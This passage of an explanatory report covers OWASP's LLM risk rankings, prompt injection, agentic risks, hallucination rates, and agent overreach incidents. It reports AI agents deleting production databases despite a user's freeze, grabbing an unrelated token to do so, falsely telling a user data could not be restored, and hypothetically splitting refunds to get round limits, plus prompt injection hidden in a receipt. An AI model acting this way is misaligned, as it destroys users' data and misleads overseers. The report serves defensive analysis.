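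It is less clear how closely the vote and the record agreed. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the agent security company Zenity, calls excessive agency the risk on which the two agree most clearly. Invicti's article makes the same claim, but it also describes sensitive information disclosure, meaning leaks of private or confidential data, as the only entry on which they fully agree. Either way, the record supported a high rank for excessive agency.

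### What a quarter of the weight can do

Weights of 75% and 25% do not settle an order by themselves, because OWASP could have applied them to ranks, to numbers of votes or to some other score. The simplest method would average the ranks:

combined rank = 0.75 × rank in the vote + 0.25 × rank in the record

The ranks in the next table are invented for illustration, but they follow the published descriptions of where the vote and the record matched or differed.

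| Risk | Vote (invented) | Record (invented) | Combined | Published place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 3 |
| Prompt injection | 1 | 11 | 3.50 | 1 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 2 | 7.25 | 7 |

This method gives the vote three-quarters of the weight and the record one quarter. Misinformation ranked ninth in the vote and second in the record, so its combined figure is 7.25. Even if it had come first in the record, the figure would have been 7.00. Equal weights would give 5.50, so a reader who trusts the record more than the vote would place misinformation well above seventh.

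The method fails for prompt injection, which it places third among these four risks although OWASP put it first. Choosing other invented ranks hardly helps. By incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten, so it ranked eleventh at best in the incident record. Even with first place in the vote, its combined figure could be no better than 3.50. To finish behind it, the voters' second choice would have to rank ninth or lower in the record, and their third choice sixth or lower. Such low ranks are very hard to reconcile with the strong support the record gave to both the risks published in second and third place.

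OWASP may instead have averaged the scores from the vote and the incident data. If prompt injection won the vote by a wide enough margin, it could have stayed first despite its low incident count. Or the project's leaders may have used their judgement to keep it first. ReversingLabs reports that the balance between vote and data determined every final place, but Invicti says prompt injection stayed first mainly because of the leaders' explanation for the low count, which would not have been needed if the formula alone had put it there.

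### Do good defences explain the missing prompt injections?

OWASP attributes the low number of publicly recorded prompt injection exploits to security teams' work against them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the OWASP document: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database."

That could be true, but the count would also be low if the databases recorded such attacks poorly. Sarker and Imran (2026) provide some evidence of poor recording. They collected 295 security advisories (public notices of software flaws) that mentioned components related to language models and were published on the code-hosting site GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026. They sorted 100 of these by hand into OWASP's 2025 categories. Most of the flaws matched familiar weaknesses in code, and prompt injection and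 supply chain risks were underrepresented.

This supports OWASP's claim that public records understate prompt injection, but it suggests a different reason. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code and publish a notice about it. Prompt injection works because a model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates them. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that "every mitigation lowers probability without reaching zero". Often there is no single line to correct, and so less reason to publish an advisory. The records would still miss such attacks if every company stopped defending against them tomorrow. (The study covers open-source software only, so it cannot show how well the harm database recorded them.)

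Sorting the records is also difficult because one incident can involve more than one risk. Suppose a customer hides an instruction in a receipt and the refund agent pays out 5,000 dollars. Prompt injection started the incident, but the agent could pay that much only because of excessive agency. Eric describes a diagram in the OWASP document that shows this relationship, with ways into a system on the outside, harms in the centre and, between them, weaknesses such as excessive agency that make an attack worse. If the classifiers gave each record only one category, they had to choose between the two risks. A short report that mentioned the payment but not the receipt would have counted as excessive agency.

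Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which also slightly weakens the explanation that good defences keep the count low. Better models are therefore unlikely to be the reason, although controls around the models might be. OWASP could test this by comparing attempted attacks with successful ones, or companies that spend heavily on defence with companies that do not. Without such a comparison, no count could challenge prompt injection's first place, because a high count could be taken as evidence of a serious risk and a low one as evidence of good defences.

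There are two better reasons than the count to rank prompt injection high. Nobody knows how to eliminate the weakness, and the possible damage grows as companies connect models to more tools. Pete Pickerill, a co-founder of the database company Liquibase, makes the second point by contrasting a manipulated chatbot that gives an embarrassing answer with a manipulated agent that takes a harmful action.

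The same reasoning could apply to excessive agency. A retailer that holds large refunds for approval stops some overreach before it does harm, and those cases never reach a public database. Many harmful cases will also stay private. If the agent overpays because somebody gave it a supervisor's credentials, the software has no flaw to report, and the retailer has little reason to publicise its mistake.

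New reporting duties may do little to fill the gaps in the record. Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours, but Constantin notes that the act governs products, not how a company deploys an agent. Excessive agency ranked high despite these gaps, so its true rank may be higher.

Specialists rank misinformation low and presumably spend less on preventing it, which would raise the number of incidents and may partly explain its high place in the record. If OWASP's explanation applies to both risks, differences in defences would therefore account for some of the gap between them in the record. Misinformation would still be just as much of a problem for a company that has also neglected it.

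False answers may also be easier for outsiders to notice. Moffatt could send Air Canada a screenshot of what its chatbot had told him, while a customer who receives too large a refund may never mention it. But employees also correct many false drafts without telling anybody. It is hard to know which effect is larger, so the record is better evidence that voters underrate misinformation than of exactly where it should rank.

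### A second list for agents

In December 2025, OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* describes the original list as covering systems that generate content and the newer one as covering systems that act autonomously. The two overlap, since excessive agency is still on the original list. OWASP advises companies to read both.

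The table groups the ten agentic risks by type of problem. The numbers are their places on OWASP's list, but the groups are not OWASP's.

| Kind of problem | Entries | Example at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Agent goal hijack (1); memory and context poisoning (6); human-agent trust exploitation (9) | Hidden text in a receipt tells the agent to approve a refund |
| Permissions | Tool misuse and exploitation (2); identity and privilege abuse (3); unexpected code execution (5) | The agent uses a supervisor's credentials to pay 5,000 dollars |
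| Failures that spread | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (4); insecure inter-agent communication (7); cascading failures (8); rogue agents (10) | One agent misreads a purchase date and several others act on it |

Some entries could fit in other groups. A supply chain attack begins with manipulation, when somebody tampers with a component, but the component then carries the problem into every system that installs it. A rogue agent, one that departs from its intended purpose, may do all its damage alone, but it belongs with the failures that spread, mainly because other agents may trust its messages.

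Permission problems take three of the top five places on the new list, which fits the rise of excessive agency on the original list. This ranking also suggests that excessive agency's third place on the original list may understate specialists' concern, because OWASP had already moved many of the risks of autonomous agents to the new one.

Neither factual error nor weak oversight has its own entry. A false statement matters here mainly when another part of the system relies on it, as with the misread purchase date. The entry for human-agent trust exploitation comes close to weak oversight, since it includes cases where a person approves a harmful action because the agent's explanation is persuasive. At the refund desk, an employee might read the agent's confident summary of a receipt and approve the payment without opening the receipt.

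### The categories used by CISA and its allies

In May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from allied countries issued guidance on AI agents that classifies the risks more broadly, into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behavioural, structural, and accountability.

All five risks could apply to the retailer's refund agent. The supervisor's credentials are a privilege risk. Leaving the 100-dollar limit in the agent's written instructions, where the payment system cannot enforce it, is a design and configuration risk. If the agent splits a large refund into smaller payments to get round a limit, that is a behavioural risk. If it passes a mistake to the agents that manage stock and accounts, that is a structural risk. If nobody can later establish why the agent paid or who was responsible for the payment, the retailer has an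 accountability problem.

The agencies do not rank these categories, so it is unclear whether they consider privilege more serious than accountability. But part of weak oversight has its own category here, which it does not have in either OWASP list. An organisation that used only the OWASP lists could restrict its agent's permissions carefully and still forget to decide who investigates a disputed refund.

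Factual error again has no separate category. It could fall under behavioural risk when an agent acts on its own error, or under structural risk when the error spreads. But the guidance covers agents, so its categories are not evidence that false answers from an ordinary chatbot matter less.

### Could limits on agents weaken security?

Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes the high rank of excessive agency. He argues in the ReversingLabs article that an AI system needs enough freedom to find and repair its own security flaws, and that a company that restricts the system too tightly will make it less capable of doing so and may end up less secure. "The cure for excessive agency is more agency," he says, provided that the company directs that agency at the right task.

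Maccherone also doubts that more approval steps would work. A security team can inspect ordinary software before release because the program stays the same, but an agent works out what to do each time it runs, so nobody can approve all of its behaviour in advance. He would instead put the effort into detecting failures quickly, finding their causes and letting the system adapt.

Other specialists in the same article argue for limiting what agents can access, though they are not replying to him directly. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells identity and login software, accepts that nobody can guarantee how a model will behave. But a company can set what the model's credentials allow without predicting what the model will do. If an attacker fools an agent that can reach only one customer's record, the attacker cannot use it to copy the whole database.

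This answers the point about unpredictability better than the point about defence. OWASP objects to agency beyond what the task needs, so an agent whose job is to repair software may properly be allowed to change code. But a company may not know in advance which systems a repair will involve. An agent that can edit the website but not the payment system cannot fix an attack that affects both.

Maccherone agrees in principle with OWASP's advice to contain the damage, but he worries mainly that companies will respond by adding more gates. A possible compromise is Pickerill's proposal that something outside the model verify the work of any agent that touches live systems. A security agent could then write a repair freely, and a separate system would test it before release. The test would take time, which matters little for a routine update but could matter a great deal during an attack.

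## How factual errors arise and which practices make them likelier

Practitioners voted misinformation near the bottom of OWASP's list, but it was near the top of the incident record, possibly because a false answer can start in many places, including the customer's question, the company's documents, the search that connects them, and the model. A false answer does harm only if a person or a program acts on it. The company that deploys the model controls most of the other factors, though people usually blame the model.

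### Sixty days to return the boots

Suppose the retailer lets its document assistant answer customers directly. A customer has bought two pairs of boots, one at full price and one in a sale, and asks how long she has to send "the boots" back. The retailer introduced a 30-day return limit for sale items in September, but the assistant tells her she has 60 days. She posts the sale pair on day 45, and the returns desk refuses a refund.

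Her question was ambiguous because the two pairs had different deadlines. The retailer makes a wrong answer more likely by judging the assistant on how many conversations it closes in one reply, and less likely by having it ask which order she means. Questions that contain a mistaken assumption are harder still. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight systems that answer from legal documents and found high error rates on such questions in a set drafted by legal experts. In their main test, the systems generally made fewer errors when a question was framed as a legal expert's than when it was framed as a civil officer's or a citizen's. A retailer that tests its assistant only with questions from its own staff will probably underestimate how often the assistant gives customers wrong answers.

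The document may also be missing or out of date. If the retailer connects a whole shared drive that nobody maintains, the old returns manual stays in the search results long after September. The retailer can reduce this risk by giving each policy an owner who removes the old version on the day the new one takes effect.

Even when the right document is there, the search may miss it. The new rule might sit in a table headed "promotional goods", while the old page is full of the words "boots" and "return". *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) tested 20 models on company annual reports and found that missing or partial retrieval accounted for 48.9% of 20,682 failures.

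The search method affects how often a model makes errors, but no method is best for every model. On questions about the European Union's data protection law, Das and colleagues found at least one unsupported or contradicted claim in 20.1% of GPT-5's answers when it used a keyword search, and in 36.2% when it used a search that matches by meaning. For GPT-4, the rates were 30.9% with the keyword search and 20.1% with the search by meaning. A retailer that installs a default search and checks only the final answers cannot tell whether errors come from the search or the model. Testing the search separately, on questions whose correct passage is already known, would show whether it finds the right text.

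The old page gives 60 days for boots and does not mention sales, so the model fills the gap with a fluent guess. It is more likely to do this if it has been told always to give a helpful answer, and less likely if it has been told to pass the customer to an employee when the documents don't settle the question.

The retailer then sends the reply without checking it, so the mistake reaches the customer. An employee could read the reply first, although reviewers miss errors too, or ordinary software could compare any deadline in the reply with the one in the order system.

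Finally, the customer relies on the answer. A program could rely on it too. For example, a refund agent that finds "60 days" in the customer's record may pay a claim it should refuse. In a well-studied version of this problem in software development, a model recommends a package (a ready-made piece of code) that does not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models did this. If a company lets its tools install any package the model names, an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name for the tools to install. Allowing installation only from an approved list prevents this.

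### Why models guess

Language models are first trained to predict text, a stage called pretraining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that this stage alone produces false statements, even if everything in the training text is true. Models learn spelling well because its patterns recur constantly, but there is no pattern from which to work out a stranger's birthday. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

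Kalai and colleagues prove a link between writing true statements and recognising them. They consider a collection of statements, half of them true and half random errors, and sort it into true and false using the probability the model assigns to each statement. This sorting will label some errors true and some true statements false. They prove that the model's rate of false output is, roughly, at least twice its rate of sorting mistakes. The result assumes that there are many more possible wrong answers than right ones, and that the model's probabilities match its training text reasonably well overall.

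A model can't work out a retailer's returns deadline from general knowledge of shops, because the deadline is an arbitrary fact, like a birthday, and doesn't follow regular patterns as spelling does. It may also appear on only one page of the internet.

Developers train models further after pretraining, and could teach them to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Say a model has a 30% chance of being right about the boots. If errors carry no penalty, its expected score from guessing is:

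0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

Declining scores 0, so guessing pays. If a wrong answer costs one point, the expected score becomes:

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4

Declining is now better. With a penalty of L points for an error, guessing is better than declining only if the chance of being right is above L / (1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty. For the answer with a 30% chance of being right, declining is better if the penalty is above about 0.43 points.

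A company can make the same calculation in money. If a right answer saves the retailer a 5-dollar phone call and a wrong one costs it 50 dollars, ten times as much, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 91% likely to be right. A retailer that pays its supplier for every conversation closed without an employee sets the penalty for a wrong answer at zero, which recreates the incentive that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

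OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. On accuracy alone, the older model scores two points higher. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, the older model would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer one −4.

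In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models guess less when told the penalty for an error, using the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. With a one-point penalty, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 once the question stated the scoring rule, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.43 to 0.46. With penalties of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero even when the question stated the rule, so they would have done better by declining every question.

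The argument about tests is plausible, but these experiments don't establish how much of the guessing it explains. They changed the instructions given to finished models, whereas the argument concerns how developers train and select models. Three of the four researchers were at OpenAI when they wrote the 2025 paper. A company that makes models benefits from an explanation that puts much of the blame on other people's tests, though this doesn't affect the mathematics of pretraining.

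### Error rates in 2026

Published error rates for 2026 range from almost zero to around 60%, largely because researchers count different things and use questions that vary widely in difficulty.

Spörer's finance test shows how much the definition of hallucination matters. Twenty models each answered questions from 495 annual reports on topics such as revenue, cash flow and business segments. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a "hallucination rate" of 0.08%, but its accuracy was 76.6%. The hallucination rate counted only fabricated content, so a model that copied a real figure from the wrong year made an error without hallucinating, though the difference would hardly matter to an investor who relied on that figure. The model scores also leave out cases where the search failed, so a complete system would do worse. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest accuracy, also graded most of the answers, including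 its own.

*Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) reports even more reassuring results for agents that explore data, including US companies' annual filings. Most models had a hallucination rate of zero. But the study defined a hallucination as a finding that was true and could not have come from the supplied data, such as a fact the model remembered from training. The rate therefore tests well whether a model sticks to its sources but is a poor guide to how often it is wrong.

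In law, the error rate depends heavily on whether one counts claims or answers. Das and colleagues found problems in only 1.5% of the individual claims that GPT-5 with keyword search made about data protection law, but its answers averaged about 18 claims each, so a fifth of the answers contained at least one problem. The study's exact rates need some caution, because a count limited to claims that the evidence contradicts should give lower figures than the broader count, but for the same system on Luxembourg's civil code it gave 16.6% of answers, compared with 8.3% for the broader count.

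Newer models do not always make fewer errors. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting case citations. Early GPT-3.5 models invented or mismatched about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release by mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. For software packages, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* reports almost the same error rate for the best model in its 2026 group as for the best model in a 2024 study.

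Results for systems that answer from documents depend heavily on whether the documents contain the answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested two commercial products, CustomGPT.ai and Google's Gemini with its file search, and separated ordinary questions from "canaries", which are questions about information missing from the documents. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured invention directly by generating fictional documents from a database and asking about people and things that appear nowhere in them, so any specific answer had to be invented. Roig works at Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI systems to companies, and tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

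*HalluHard* (2026) used 950 deliberately difficult multi-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and coding. Its results therefore indicate what can go wrong with demanding questions, not what a typical user sees.

| Study | Task | System | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spörer | Questions on annual reports, search failures excluded | Claude Opus 4.6 | Wrong or incomplete answers | 11.6% |
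| Spörer | Same | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fabricated content | 0.08% |
| *Hunt Instead of Wait* | Findings from company filings | Gemini 3 Flash; Claude 4.5 Sonnet | True findings with no basis in the data | 1.8%; 5.0% |
| Das and colleagues | Data protection law; civil code | GPT-5 with keyword search | Answers with an unsupported or contradicted claim | 20.1%; 8.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | Drafting legal documents | GPT-5.1 | Citations to invented or mismatched cases | 6.6% |
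| *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* | Writing code | Five models from Claude Haiku 4.5 to GPT-5.4-mini | Mentions of packages that do not exist | 3.6% to 5.0% |
| *Why RAGs Hallucinate* | Questions on supplied documents | CustomGPT.ai; Gemini | Wrong answers, canaries excluded | About 2% each |
| Roig | Questions about things absent from the documents | Best of 35 open-weight models | Invented answers, shortest documents | 1.2% |
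| *HalluHard* | Hard professional conversations | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | Statements without support | Just over 30% |

None of these studies tested the strongest models on sale in December 2026, so the table may overstate errors at a company that uses them. Errors may be more common than the table suggests where a company runs a cheap model over a poorly maintained shared drive. For the refund desk, the closest comparison is probably the 2% in the test of commercial products, if the retailer's documents are complete.

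### Twenty steps at 99%

An error rate of 1% or 2% sounds small, but an agent may need to get many things right in a row. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, all n of them succeed with probability pⁿ. For 20 steps at 99% accuracy:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

At 95% accuracy:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

So a drop of four percentage points in each step turns a task that usually succeeds into one that usually fails.

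The steps in a real task are rarely independent. Suppose the agent makes 20 decisions using the same returns policy, and there is a 5% chance that the policy is out of date. The decisions will be either all right or all wrong, so the whole task succeeds 95% of the time. If each decision had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the task would succeed only 36% of the time.

The figures from Das and colleagues suggest that errors in the claims within an answer are somewhat independent. For GPT-5 with keyword search on data protection law, independent errors in 1.5% of claims would put at least one error in about 24% of answers. The actual figure was 20.1%. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker system, the same calculation for questions on the civil code gives 70%, but the actual figure was 45.8%. Part of the difference comes from answers varying in length, but errors also seem to cluster in some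 answers.

Agents can also notice and correct their mistakes. If an agent is 95% accurate at each step but repairs four out of five errors, only 1% of steps end wrong, and the chance of completing all 20 steps correctly rises to 82%. If checking also introduces an error into one correct step in a hundred, that chance falls to 67%.

Liu and colleagues saw both effects when they built an agent to check legal citations, with a limit of 30 steps for each excerpt. Many genuine cases were missing from the free database it searched first. Running on GPT-5, the agent confirmed 40 of these through other sources instead of declaring them fake. But in 39.7% of runs it repeated a citation lookup, often after reaching a dead end. In 8.2% it repeated a successful search of a court opinion, which sometimes unsettled a correct conclusion. It ran out of steps in 29.5% of runs.

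The formula is therefore a useful warning about long tasks, but it poorly predicts how any particular one will turn out. A company would get a better estimate by running the whole task many times and counting how often it ends correctly, since measuring each step separately misses both how errors cluster and how some are corrected along the way.

### Air Canada's chatbot and its website

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline had to pay for a single wrong answer from its chatbot. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim a bereavement fare after travelling, and linked to the airline's policy page, which contradicted this.

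Moffatt also telephoned the airline on the day of the chat, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about 380 dollars each way. The Civil Resolution Tribunal saw no evidence that the employee had discussed applying for the reduction after travel. Moffatt then bought two flights for a total of 1,630.36 dollars and applied for the reduction within a week, well within the time limit the chatbot had given. When the airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", it also said it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. It offered a 200-dollar coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

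Air Canada told the tribunal that the correct information was on its website. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, replied that customers had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not, or to check one against the other. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He awarded Moffatt the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the $979.48 that the flights would have cost with the bereavement fare.

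Air Canada failed to keep its chatbot's answers consistent with its own policy. Staff could have found the contradiction by asking the chatbot about each rule on the bereavement page. A link to the page did not help, because the customer had no reason to open it.

### Deloitte's missing references

The Deloitte case involved experts and a document that presumably went through several drafts. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the firm in December 2024 to review a welfare system that automatically penalises jobseekers, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. The report, dated 4 July 2025, found widespread problems with the system and cost the government 440,000 Australian dollars (about 290,000 US dollars).

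Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, checked the citations and found that some of the works did not exist. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, counted three invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment. The revised version, posted on the department's website on 3 October, omitted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes and had a rewritten reference list. Willison (2025) quotes its correction note, which dates the update to 26 September.

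In the new version, Deloitte also disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models, to help create the report. Newsday (2025) calls the errors "apparent" AI errors, which is fair because Deloitte's disclosure did not amount to admitting that the model invented the references. BusinessNow reports that Deloitte agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee.

Deloitte evidently did not check every reference, and the department published the report without noticing the errors. Looking up each title in a library catalogue would have exposed the invented works, and opening the judgment would have exposed the false quotation.

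Deloitte wrote that the corrections "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings, and recommendations" (quoted in Fortune, 2025), and the department agreed. If that is true, the references were not supporting the findings, and a reader who took them as evidence was misled about how much research lay behind the report.

### What grounding and permission to decline achieve

Grounding can greatly reduce hallucinations, but it does not eliminate them. On the deliberately hard questions in *HalluHard*, giving Claude Opus 4.5 a web search tool cut its hallucination rate from about 60% to just over 30%.

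Grounding does little when the documents are wrong, and it can make a mistake look better supported. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, CustomGPT.ai gave 64 wrong answers to ordinary questions and Gemini gave 70, each out of 3,000 answers in total. CustomGPT.ai cited sources for 98% of its wrong answers, and Gemini had retrieved passages for all of its wrong answers. Usually the search had found related text that was not enough to answer the question, and the model answered anyway. A retailer that took a citation as proof of accuracy would have accepted nearly all of these answers.

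Telling a model that it may decline to answer addresses this problem, but a sentence in the instructions may not be enough. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave models a passage from a US court opinion and asked them to choose what an earlier case had decided. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir replaced the right answer with a similar decision from another case. Although "None of the listed holdings" was always an option, the six language models chose a wrong decision in 38% to 86% of the altered items. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best and GPT-4o mini, a much older model, did worst.

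Demir also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong option in 30% of the items with no right answer. But it also declined in 26% of the items that did have one, while every language model declined in fewer than 8%. With that much caution, the refund desk would send many routine questions to employees.

Companies can also make a model decline to answer when its answers are inconsistent. In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues asked each model the same question twice and had it decline if the answers differed. The published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. Right answers also fell, by ten and seven percentage points respectively. The method catches guesses that change between attempts, but it misses errors that the model repeats, such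 as a 60-day returns period taken from an old manual.

### What source checking and a narrower scope achieve

A second model can check the first. Demir accepted Gemini 3.8 Flash's answer only if a cheap decision model chose the same one, and wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of items. The share of correct answers hardly changed, but people had to review 12.7% of items unnecessarily, up from 3.0%. The remaining errors are those that both models made. In one of Demir's examples, all six language models chose the same wrong decision.

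Checking a document against its sources catches some kinds of error better than others. Using GPT-5, Liu and colleagues' agent found 84.4% of the errors they had planted in legal documents, while the same model without search tools found 58.2%. The agent found most invented cases but only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. Only about four in ten of its warnings were correct. Claude Code, a commercial agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of its warnings were correct.

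The simplest check is whether a source exists. It would have caught Deloitte's invented references, but it misses another common error, which is citing a real source for something it does not support. A public database that Demir cites listed 2,203 court matters involving AI errors by 19 October 2026, and 933 of them included this kind of error.

Requiring an exact quotation is stricter. *Show Your Work* (2026) describes a test in which models answer questions about US company filings and must give the value, the page and a quoted line, so that a program can confirm the line appears there. A model could still quote a genuine line about the wrong year, so the paper separately reports wrong answers that pass every check.

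One way to narrow the scope is to give the model less to read. In Roig's tests, when the documents ran to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the best model invented answers to 1.19% of the questions whose answers were not in the documents. The rate nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens, and at 200,000 every model tested exceeded 10%. Only 11 of the 35 models could take the longest documents, so the results are not fully comparable across lengths, but the increase is steep. It suggests that the retailer should give its assistant only the returns chapter of the manual.

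A model that is good at finding facts can still invent answers. On the shortest documents, Qwen3 235B answered about 89% of all questions correctly but invented answers to more than 20% of the questions about information the documents did not contain. A retailer that tested the model only on questions covered by its manual would miss this problem.

Narrowing the scope can leave out the page that matters. If the 30-day rule for sale items is in the promotions chapter, an assistant limited to the returns chapter will not find it. Spörer's system passed five passages to the model for each question, and doubling that to ten brought no meaningful gain for the cost, so adding more text is not a reliable remedy. The retailer's staff have to know which document answers which question and keep that information up to date.

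## How agents exceed their authority and which practices make it likelier

A document assistant that misses the 30-day rule for sale boots gives the customer a wrong deadline, and a refund agent that misses it may pay her a refund she isn't owed. But an agent can have its facts right and still do something the company never allowed. In the best-documented business cases, the customer using the agent had stated limits in words, but the software enforced much looser ones. Narrower permissions protect better than firmer instructions, though they can make an agent less useful.

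### From complaint to payment

Suppose a customer writes that a 60-dollar kettle arrived broken. The retailer states the agent's authority in standing instructions, which give the agent the goal of resolving complaints about damaged goods and tell it to refer any refund above 100 dollars to an employee.

The agent then makes a plan: find the order, look at the customer's photo, work out the amount, pay it and write to the customer. The model generates a new plan for each complaint instead of following one written by the retailer, and the plan may include a step that nobody considered, such as cancelling the rest of the order.

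For each step, the agent chooses among the tools that a developer connected to it, perhaps months earlier. To pay the refund, the tool presents a credential, often a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. The payment system checks that the token is valid and covers a payment of that size, then executes the request. The software enforces permission at this check, but the payment system receives neither the complaint nor the instructions. The customer receives 60 dollars and a polite email.

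Different people usually control what an agent is told it may do and what it is able to do. The head of customer service writes the instructions, a developer creates the token, and the payment company decides what a token can do. If the head of customer service lowers the agent's limit from 100 dollars to 50, she changes only the instructions, and the token still allows whatever it allowed before. The gap between the agent's instructions and its access can also widen while the instructions stay the same, for example if the developer swaps in a more powerful token to fix an unrelated fault.

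### One design fault at a time

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces the weakness to three root causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. A refund agent designed to avoid all three can read only the order it is working on, refund up to 100 dollars to the card that paid, and send the customer a fixed confirmation message. After 20 refunds in a day, the payment tool stops until an employee has reviewed them, so the agent can wrongly give away at most 2,000 dollars before someone checks.

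Excessive functionality means an agent's tools can do more than its task needs. Suppose the retailer replaces the fixed confirmation with a general email tool that can send any text to any address. The agent can still give away only 2,000 dollars, but it can also send a stranger the name, address and purchases of every customer whose order it opens. In one of OWASP's examples, a developer needs an agent to read documents and picks a ready-made extension that can also change and delete them. In another, a tool from an early trial stays connected after the developer has chosen a better one.

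An agent has excessive permissions when it has the right tool but the tool's credential allows too much. If the payment tool uses a supervisor's login with a 5,000-dollar limit, the agent can give away 5,000 dollars 20 times before the stop, for a total of 100,000 dollars.

An agent has excessive autonomy when it can take an important action without an independent check beforehand. Suppose the retailer restores the login that limits each refund to 100 dollars, but removes the stop after 20 refunds because staff find it annoying. If 200 complaints arrive each day, the agent can give away 20,000 dollars a day (200 × 100) until somebody notices.

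The effects of the last two faults multiply. With the supervisor's login and no stop, the worst case is 200 × 5,000 dollars, or 1 million dollars a day. Restoring the stop would cut that by a factor of ten, and restoring the 100-dollar login would cut it by a factor of fifty. A retailer that can't fix everything at once can still greatly reduce its exposure by fixing one fault.

### Replit, July 2025

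In July 2025, an AI agent from Replit, a service that builds software from instructions in ordinary language, deleted a user's live database although he had declared a freeze on all changes and told it not to proceed without his approval. The user was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. According to Fortune (2025), the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

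Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction to the agent not to make changes, and its permissions stayed the same. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his complaint of 20 July that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in products like Replit. He added that the agent had broken the freeze again seconds after he posted this.

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. He tried the restore function anyway and it worked, so in the end he probably lost mostly time. If he had believed the agent, its factual error could have made the deletion permanent.

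Much of the coverage focused on the agent's apology, which is poor evidence of what went wrong. The agent wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", but Lemkin had described 17 July as his seventh day of building software this way. It also wrote that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty, but a model writes such an explanation afterwards, in reply to a question. In the tests for *HANDBOOK.md*, an agent's account of its own work was the least reliable part of the record.

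Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve its restore function and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. The separation is probably the most valuable change for everyday work, because it limits what a mistaken agent can reach.

### PocketOS, April 2026

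PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is a first-hand account by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

The agent was doing routine work in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, when it found that some credentials did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted. The agent sent a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the database, to delete the volume, which held production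 data. Railway's API did not ask for confirmation.

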